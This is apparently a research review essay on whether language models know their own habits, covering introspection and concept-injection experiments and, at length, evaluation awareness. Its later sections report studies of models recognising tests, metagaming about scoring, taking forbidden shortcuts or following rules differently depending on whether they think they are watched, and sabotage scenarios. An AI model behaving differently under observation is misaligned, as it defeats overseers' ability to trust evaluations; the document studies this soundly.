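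Moltbook therefore had some products of a culture but showed little sign of the process that normally creates them. Many of the agents could probably have explained the joke about backups, since it depends on facts that language models can describe well. But each model could do this on its own, so it wouldn't show that they had a joke in common.

### After the first weeks

In February, Moltbook introduced a test meant to keep people out, a lobster-themed maths puzzle in scrambled text that models could solve much faster than humans. People can still get past it by giving the puzzle to a model, and it doesn't show whether an agent is posting on its owner's orders. Meta bought the site on 10 March and moved its team into the company's Superintelligence Labs.

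The site is still running. By June it claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 were verified as having a human owner. But only 3,479 accounts posted in the fifteen days that Cha and Kim studied in April and May. The busiest tenth of those accounts wrote 78% of the posts, and one account posted about every three and a half minutes.

Crustafarianism has also become harder to study because journalists and researchers have described it so often that newer models were probably trained on their accounts. If an agent mentions Lorb now, it may have learned the name from another agent, its owner, or an article about the religion.

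## Can a model describe its own habits?

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the idea of behavioural self-awareness. To test whether models know their own habits, the team fine-tuned them on examples that showed a new habit but never described it. In one example, which Lindsey (2026) gives in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they trained a model to prefer risky options, then asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

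Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained open models to have three habits from the original paper:

- choosing gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one
- writing insecure code
- playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word without using the word itself or letting the user guess it

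They then asked the model questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", or had it choose from a list of ten words the one it wanted the user to say. The table gives the share of answers that they classed as self-aware. The last two columns are for two secret words.

| What they added to the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
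| One rank-1 adapter | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a model whose original numbers stay fixed. Where part of the model would normally multiply its input *x* by a table of numbers *W*, the version with an adapter computes

(*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*) *x*

Fine-tuning changes only two small tables, *A* and *B*, whose rank is *r*, and α scales their effect. At rank 1, *A* is a single row and *B* a single column. Multiplying *A* by the input *x* then gives one number, so the adapter can only vary how much of *B* it adds. If the original table *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, fine-tuning adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A steering vector is simpler because it adds the same list of numbers for every input.

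Surprisingly, such a small change can produce both a habit and a description of it, which suggests an explanation that involves no self-knowledge. If one list of numbers pushes everything the model writes towards risk, it would also push the model to answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" That answer would be one more risky choice, not a report about the earlier ones. A useful control is to ask the same model what a cautious accountant prefers. If it says "risk" again, its answer about itself is little evidence of self-knowledge.

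Bozoukov and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the vectors simply make a model admit to any bad habit. When they added the vector for gambling and asked about code, only about a fifth of the answers claimed that the model wrote insecure code. With the vector for insecure code, about a tenth claimed that the model liked risk. The two vectors also pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the experiment gives no evidence that models have a general ability to describe themselves.

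Lindsey also summarises an experiment that is harder to explain as a push towards one word. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights, for instance giving a flat's size twice the weight of its price. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Random weights can't be guessed from general knowledge, and a leaning towards one kind of answer isn't enough to get several of them right.

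### Predicting everyday behaviour

Most of a model's habits come from ordinary training, not from an experimenter deliberately training in one simple tendency. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know about these habits. They used six small or mid-size models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran each of the last three with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

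The nine evaluations covered demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, misuse of tools under pressure, exam knowledge, giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, and picking a wrong answer that earns more points. They also covered breaking an airline's rules while acting as its customer-service agent, transferring the airline's customers to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

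Blandfort and Pawar split each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the habit in each. For giving in to users, each condition was an exam subject, so a model might abandon 30% of its correct answers in philosophy but only 10% in chemistry. They compared the measured rates with the rates that models predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted and measured rates rose and fell together perfectly, while a model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored 0.

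| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **Given a description of the situation** | |
| The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| **Given the model's record in other conditions** | |
| The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| **Given the exact test items** | |
| The model, about itself | +0.24 |
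| The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |
| **Given nothing from the model** | |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

A model's answers about itself seem to fit any AI assistant, because asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well. Similarly, someone who predicts that she will be hungrier before lunch than after it will usually be right, but she would be just as right about her neighbours. Without the control rows, +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge.

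The +0.35 exaggerates the point a little because it comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual mistakes, while the +0.24 comes from one model at a time. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a fairer comparison, checking each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with that of other models, which is almost no difference.

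A model can show self-knowledge only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the reliable variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* 0.9, the share would be about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for exam knowledge, because the models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. Failing to show self-knowledge about exams therefore means little.

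On the two airline evaluations, where there was much more to know, asking a model about itself worked better than asking it about AI agents in general, by 0.20. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better. There were also only seven conditions per model, and the models saw only the start of each task.

Models consistently made more favourable predictions when asked about themselves by name than when asked about AI agents in general. When they had only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves. They also predicted higher rates for themselves on exam knowledge. The three leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, but the comparison was too imprecise to exclude a small improvement. Some models may also have behaved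 unusually well because they recognised the tests.

Models might also know about their bad behaviour but be reluctant to admit it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in an early round with the six smaller models, using a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They asked a model how many behaviours on a list it would do, but not which ones. They then compared the counts with and without the sensitive behaviour on the list to infer whether the model would do it. They found no hidden self-knowledge.

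### Why a trained-in habit may be easier to describe

The two sets of results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. General knowledge about AI assistants would suggest that a model writes secure code and has no wish to hear the word "ring", so a fine-tuned model that says otherwise must have learned this from its fine-tuning. General knowledge is often roughly right about everyday behaviour, so there a model's own answer shows self-knowledge only if it adds something to that general knowledge.

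The questions also differ in difficulty. "Risk-seeking" describes one overall tendency, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how a tendency varies between situations. A model that gave in 20% of the time and predicted 20% for every subject would score 0. But this difference doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, because their overall levels were wrong too. Their direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low for misuse of tools.

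Blandfort and Pawar suggest a deeper reason. A model computes each answer as it gives it, but it never computes how often it would give in across a thousand conversations. That rate exists only as a pattern in its behaviour, so there may be nothing inside the model that corresponds to it. A taste for gambling is also a pattern across many conversations, yet models can describe it. The steering vector could explain the difference. If fine-tuning adds nearly the same list of numbers every time the model runs, the taste for gambling has a counterpart inside the model at any given moment, while a tendency to give in more often over philosophy than over chemistry may not.

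Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had been trained on, but not other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so they had partly learned to describe how they behaved before it.

### Injecting a thought

Describing a habit correctly doesn't require introspection. To test for that, Lindsey, who also worked on Anthropic's rhyme experiment, changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. He first published the work in 2025. The procedure was:

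1. Record the model's internal numbers as it is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model reads the question and answers, replace the numbers *h* at one layer with *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength.
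4. Compare the answers with those from trials without an injection.

Asking a model "Do you detect an injected thought?" is a better test than asking what it is thinking about. If the injection makes the model more likely to write "love", it can answer the second question with "I am thinking about love" without having noticed anything. To correctly answer "yes" to the first, it has to register something unusual before it names the concept. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

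Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one in 100 trials, although some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" any more often.

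In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept clearly affected what the model wrote, but the model didn't report the effect. Similarly, the source of a cultural reference could influence a model's choice of words without any sign in its answers that it had noticed.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

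Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to jokes. He gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

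Injecting the concept after the word appeared did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, not just on rereading the conversation. If someone asked a model whether it meant "one does not simply" as an allusion, its answer could in principle draw on its earlier state in a similar way.

The same experiment is a reason not to trust the answer much. The model had not chosen "bread", yet it claimed the word and explained why it had come up, as people also do. A model could also accept a word as intended without knowing that it alludes to something. To test for that knowledge, researchers could choose a phrase that is both a famous film quotation and ordinary advice, inject either the film or the ordinary meaning, fill in the phrase, and ask whether the model had meant to quote anything.

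### What the later tests found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model gave a false report in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

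When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" in about three quarters of cases. A model that could partly identify the injected concept should have guessed something related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd but can't identify it. When a model names the concept correctly, the injection may simply have made that word more likely.

They also asked questions that a sensible model should answer with "no". At one of the settings that worked best, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injected thoughts in itself, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole effect, though it probably explains a good part of it. In the small models tested for *Introspection Fine-Tuning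 (IFT)* (2026), this tendency explained the whole effect, because injections raised the probability of "yes" just as much for unrelated factual questions.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the best evidence that larger models do more than agree when asked whether they detect an injection. The researchers traced the effect inside Google's Gemma 3 27B and found features that respond to an injection and suppress other features that produce a "no" answer by default. The untuned base model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another open model first became able to tell the difference after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

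Developers often train models to deny having thoughts, which may hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%.

Even if a model really detects something, it might not be detecting injected thoughts in particular. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its internal numbers. Two open models that had passed the original test often called this an injected thought as well. Even when given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues argue that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity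 to anything unusual. They could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

This criticism matters for memes because a cultural reference that suits the conversation isn't unusual, so a mechanism that detects unusual states would miss it. To recognize that it is quoting Boromir, a model also has to identify what it is quoting, and the models in these experiments were worst at naming the concept.

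### What models learn about themselves from reading

If models' descriptions of themselves are mostly general, they may come from what people write about AI, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by training four versions of a small model from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training data consisted of invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems that behaved badly or well. For a third, they filtered out most writing about AI using a list of terms.

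Each version then chose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios, where one action was harmful or deceptive. A typical question was whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not from the second.

| Training text | First set | Second set |
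|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to new situations and persisted after further training to act as an assistant. After that training, when both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Each question appeared with its two options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score exactly 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% may therefore mean only that the model's choices were closer to random. The rise also disappeared in the second set.

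Tice and colleagues present these choices as behaviour, but the models only said what they would do in an imagined situation. The experiment is therefore at least as informative about self-description as about behaviour. It shows that what a model reads about AI can change what it says an AI assistant would do. Blandfort and Pawar's results give reason to doubt that its actions would change to match. The personality questionnaire that Tice and colleagues also used has the same limitation, because it also records which of several written options a model picks.

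### Training in a catchphrase

These experiments suggest how to test memetic awareness properly. Researchers could invent a sitcom in which a caretaker says "mind the kettle" before every avoidable accident. They could then fine-tune one copy of a model on conversations in which it says this when a user is about to make a silly mistake, but never comments on the phrase. They could train a second copy to say "lock the piano", from another invented sitcom. They would also give both copies a few made-up reviews and fan posts about both shows, none of which mention the model.

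Each copy would then know two catchphrases and use one. In a new conversation, the researchers would ask each copy whether it has a catchphrase, where the phrase comes from and why anyone would find it funny. The first copy could learn the origin of "mind the kettle" from the reviews, but it would not have read anywhere that it uses this phrase rather than the other. To answer fully, it would have to connect its habit with the reference.

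Next, the researchers would ask the first copy to predict how often it uses "mind the kettle" in different kinds of conversation. Suppose it uses the phrase in 40% of conversations about cooking, 15% of those about travel and 1% of those about a death in the family. If it predicts roughly these rates, it can describe when it uses the joke. If it predicts 20% for all three, it can report the habit but not when it occurs. The researchers would have to measure the rates in new conversations after all training had finished, because further training can change the habit.

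Several controls would be needed:

- Ask each copy how often AI assistants in general use each phrase. If the answers are the same as those about itself, they are not evidence of self-knowledge.
- Check each copy's predictions against the other copy's behaviour as well as its own.
- Ask which phrase a friend of the user probably overuses. A copy that answers "mind the kettle" to this too may simply have the phrase on its mind.
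- Show another model a sample of the conversations and have it predict the rates. If it does better than the copy itself, the copy has no special access to its own habit.

The researchers could test whether a copy knows it is making the reference in a particular sentence by inserting the phrase into some of its responses and asking each time whether it had meant to quote the sitcom. They could then change its internal state before the phrase appeared, as Lindsey did with "bread", and see whether its answer changed. Because a model can know it has a catchphrase without understanding the joke, they should also include misuses of the phrase, such as saying "mind the kettle" after an accident nobody could have prevented.

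The Make Me Say results suggest that a model could often name its phrase, but *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that it would be poor at predicting when it would use that phrase. No published experiment appears to have run the whole test, though researchers have tried several parts of it.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) asked models whether they had unusual response habits and supplied the start of the answer, such as "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I". This could help with a model that denies having habits. But a model without any would also have to finish the sentence, so the answers need to be compared with what such a model invents.

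*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) offers a way to check a model's answers about its habits. The researchers taught a model new words for styles of response, such as very long or flattering answers, and asked it about them. Another model turned the first model's descriptions into instructions, and the researchers tested those. In the catchphrase test, one could give such an instruction to an untrained copy of the model and see whether it started using the joke in the same places.

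An easy first step would be to question the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained to mention goblins. The rates at which those models mention goblins under different prompts have already been measured, and researchers could replace the goblins with a creature that has not been in the news.

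## Does a model know when it is being tested?

Models also comment on their circumstances. In the best-known case, in March 2024, Anthropic staff were testing how well Claude 3 Opus could find a fact in a long text. They planted a sentence naming figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious pizza toppings among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. When they asked about pizza toppings, the model quoted the right sentence but added that it seemed out of place. According to VentureBeat, the response also said that someone may have put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

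Developers call this kind of test a needle in a haystack. The needle is the planted sentence, and only that sentence answers the question, so a correct reply shows that the model can use a detail buried in a very long input. The score depends only on whether the model finds the needle, and nobody had set out to measure remarks like this one.

VentureBeat wrote in its headline that Claude 3 "knew" about the test. The model's remark about being tested was correct and unprompted, and it gave a sensible reason. Sceptics can reply that people who find a silly question in the middle of a long survey often say that someone must be checking whether they are awake, and a model trained on human writing could say the same without any idea that it was a model being evaluated. Claude 3 also hedged by offering a joke as the other explanation.

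To make the remark, the model had to notice that a sentence about pizza didn't belong, which is more than GPT-4o managed with "ukulele". But the model could have noticed this without knowing anything about its own situation. The published evidence was an anecdote, so it doesn't show how often the model said such things. It would help to know whether the model also suspected a test when a real user's files contained a stray sentence, such as a recipe pasted into a contract by accident. If so, it was reacting to the sentence being out of place.

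Discussions of such cases often run together three claims:

- The model says that it is in a test.
- The model can tell tests from real use.
- Recognising a test changes what the model does.

The pizza remark is evidence only that a model sometimes says it suspects a test. The model answered correctly about the toppings, and presumably would have done so if it had suspected nothing.

### From situational awareness to one narrower question

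According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) covers seven components of situational awareness. In one of them, STAGES, a model reads short pieces of text and must decide whether each comes from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning real use. A version of OpenAI's o3 gave the wrong answer to another question in the dataset, about whether something is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior".

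A total score over seven components is hard to interpret because a model can answer some of the questions from its fine-tuning, while recognising a test requires a different ability. Contamination may also have raised the scores of models released since 2024.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a separate test around the distinction in STAGES. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and had nine leading models classify each one. Li and colleagues later used the same basic method with newer models. After reading a transcript, a model answers up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that indicate a test.

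Both teams summarise the scores with a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(test scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

Suppose two tests score 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.2. If we pair each test with each real conversation, the test has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

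A big advantage of the AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the scores. Asking "Is this a test?" may make a model more suspicious of everything, but if every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same. Li and colleagues point out that this protection is only partial, because the question might raise suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

In Needham and colleagues' data, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, with scores from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

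### What else could produce these scores

Models can clearly separate these transcripts, but they may do it by recognising something other than a test, and the simplest possibility is format. In Li and colleagues' collection, 76% of the tests are chats, compared with 56% of the real transcripts, and the rest of both groups show agents at work. A program that called every chat a test and everything else real use would get an AUROC of about 0.60 while ignoring what the transcripts say. Many tests also look like exams. A school maths problem with no greeting and no reason for asking is easy to recognise as a test, much as readers can tell from "Old bankers never die" that a pun is coming.

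The writing style of the model in a transcript also affects how test-like the transcript seems to the model judging it. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations with each of the six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Overall, the identity of the model in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. If most of the real transcripts in a collection come from Claude, a judge can do well by recognising Claude's style. The effect remained even when other models rewrote as many as the last nine messages.

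Sometimes the right answer is unclear. GDPval is a benchmark of realistic professional tasks. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind GDPval transcripts, the model almost never said they were tests, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it said so about nine times in ten. Both answers are reasonable, because the tasks resemble real work but were collected for a benchmark.

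### The same work, real and simulated

A better comparison keeps the task the same and changes only whether the situation is real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for coding. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and summarised what each person had wanted done. They then ran the same tasks in a simulation, in which a second model played the user and made up the software's responses. Finally, they gave models one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation.

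Once the tasks matched, most of the apparent ability to recognise a test disappeared. Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

Models could again tell tests from ordinary coding sessions when the tasks were unusual. In these scenarios, also written by the institute, a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has a chance to sabotage safety research. The models often explained that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high. Inferring a test from the subject is sensible, since few people give a model such work, but a real session on the same subject might look just as suspicious. Souly and colleagues accept that this kind of cue may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they want to test for arise only in situations that models are rarely in.

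Differences in style could have helped or misled the judges, because the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had produced the simulated sessions it saw. The result also applies to one carefully built simulation. Sonnet 4.5 found that simulation less test-like than the standard version of the same software in 74% of comparisons, so a cruder one would have been easier to spot.

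### What models say and what they can tell

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test without a prompt to do so. They search its answers and, where the developer allows it, the reasoning that the model writes before answering. In the institute's sabotage scenarios, the two newest Claude models mentioned the possibility of a test at these rates:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
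|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

The newer model mentioned being tested less often, but when Souly and colleagues asked it directly, it recognised tests about as well as Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better. These figures include passing mentions. A model often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task, and later reasoned as if everything were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not see its reasoning.

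Remarks about being tested can also become more common for reasons that have little to do with recognition. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. An online summary called *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. If a model learns to decline strange requests with a phrase like "this looks like a test", the phrase becomes partly a verbal habit, like the goblins, and each such refusal adds to the count.

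Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs that they recognize a test. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded how the model's internal numbers differed between the two, much as Lindsey did to find the numbers for "bread", and then measured how far new prompts shifted the numbers in the same direction. At the best layer of every model, this measure separated real users' requests from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. At some other layers it did worse than chance.

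The models' answers hardly reflected this. For every model, a judge model found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of answers. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention it, though even a close link would have been hard to find with so few positive cases. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, several models talked about tests more. This shows that the signal can affect what a model writes, but strengthening it may only have made the word "test" more likely, as the gambling vector made "risk" more likely.

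The signal was also present in base models, so a model can learn the distinction from ordinary text, where exam questions and casual requests look different. Heidari and colleagues confirmed that a random direction did not separate the prompts equally well, which rules out a fluke. But the direction they found might still represent only that a prompt sounds like an exam, rather than that the model itself is being tested.

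### A rise during training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, first reported one of the clearest measurements of how such remarks develop. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) explains that the measurement covers part of o3's original training, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make the model better at difficult tasks and had not yet given it any safety training. At intervals, researchers ran the model through alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of cases in which its reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% at the start to 20.6% by the end.

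The training had included no alignment tests, so the model was not just commenting on tests it had learned to recognize. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, which shows that the model was not adding the remark everywhere. However, the measure counted only the idea that someone was testing the model's alignment, so a model that correctly identified a coding exam would still have scored zero.

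Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised, whether or not the reasoning treats the task as a test. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in at least one test the rate went up while the length stayed about the same. Their explanation is that reasoning about what earns a high score helps a model earn one. If so, the model's tendency to reason about tests came from the rewards as well as from any text about AI in its training data.

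Training data still seems to have supplied some of the model's vocabulary. GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the evaluator, the safety research group Redwood Research. Across five alignment tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the name "Redwood" in a model's reasoning more often than "OpenAI". It appeared alongside almost any mention of deception or evaluation. The model had presumably learned the name from writing about AI safety, and was using it much as people use a catchphrase whose source they have forgotten.

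A later fall in such remarks is harder to interpret than the rise. In one test, reasoning about scoring or supervision dropped from 54.9% of cases at the end of this stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and bad behaviour nearly disappeared too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about the scoring or only stopped writing about it.

### False alarms

A model that knows when it is being tested should also know when it isn't. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study from November that checked this for six models. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a safety test called Respecting Warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of people using Codex. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of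 cases from real use.

The gap is large, but there are also many false alarms, and they matter more because real use is far more common than testing. Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of tests and 10% of real tasks, and one task in a hundred is a test. About 93% of its suspicions would then be wrong.

Ordinary conversations contain far fewer such remarks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and the model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. Hsu and Arnesen chose real situations that resembled a test, so it isn't surprising that the models were more suspicious in them.

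### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is checking. What the models thought the test was about seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

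This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the guesses caused the behaviour. A case with a clear warning may be both easier to interpret and easier to get right. The real situations also matched the test only roughly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition and leave the rest alone. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 by damping the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. Some kinds of bad behaviour then became modestly more common, particularly going along with harmful instructions, according to the system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other results changed little. This is the most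 direct evidence that recognition can affect what a model does. But the same card gives another explanation, that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. Requests that look staged have a lot in common with requests that look malicious. If the signal represents a general sense that something is wrong, damping it would make the model less careful with real users as well.

A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single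 task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

A model that had already worked out that it was in a behaviour test should have learned little from the line, so the size of the drop suggests that in many of the runs Fable 5.2 had not worked this out, or had not acted on it. The line also revealed what the test measured, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this could matter more than the word "benchmark". Adding a line about a benchmark of running speed would show which part had the effect.

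Researchers in India did something similar with ten older or smaller models, telling them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that the models followed a given rule more often when told they might be monitored. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة* gives the average gap as 5.1 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 49.5 for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1. These experiments establish that information about being watched can change a model's behaviour, but not that a model would find out this information for itself.

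### What the system cards of 2026 report

Developers now publish measurements of evaluation awareness with most major models, and the figures are generally rising. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. It described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and said the model did not always put its awareness into words. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the model's card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them, as covered in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

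An investigator with tools for reading Claude Mythos 5.2's internal state went through records of simulated conversations, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say what the choices would otherwise have been. This is a fair objection. A judge can find a plausible link between a thought and an action in a single record, but without a comparison nobody knows whether awareness of the test made the model behave better, worse or no differently.

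The problem has already stopped some evaluators from drawing conclusions. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside group that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

### Broken jokes as test items

The same doubt applies to the tests of humour. Models accepted many sentences as puns after researchers removed the pun, possibly because they recognised the kind of question. A model that identifies "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern" as an item in a pun test has some reason to expect a pun. None of the pun studies measured whether models recognised the test.

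Researchers could put sentences that resemble puns but don't work into a user's draft of a children's story and, separately, into a list of numbered test items, then ask in both cases whether each sentence contains a working pun. They would need real puns in both settings too, in case the draft made the model less likely to report any pun. If the model still recognised the real puns in the draft but rejected more of the broken ones there than in the list, some of its mistakes on the list came from its guess about the expected answer.
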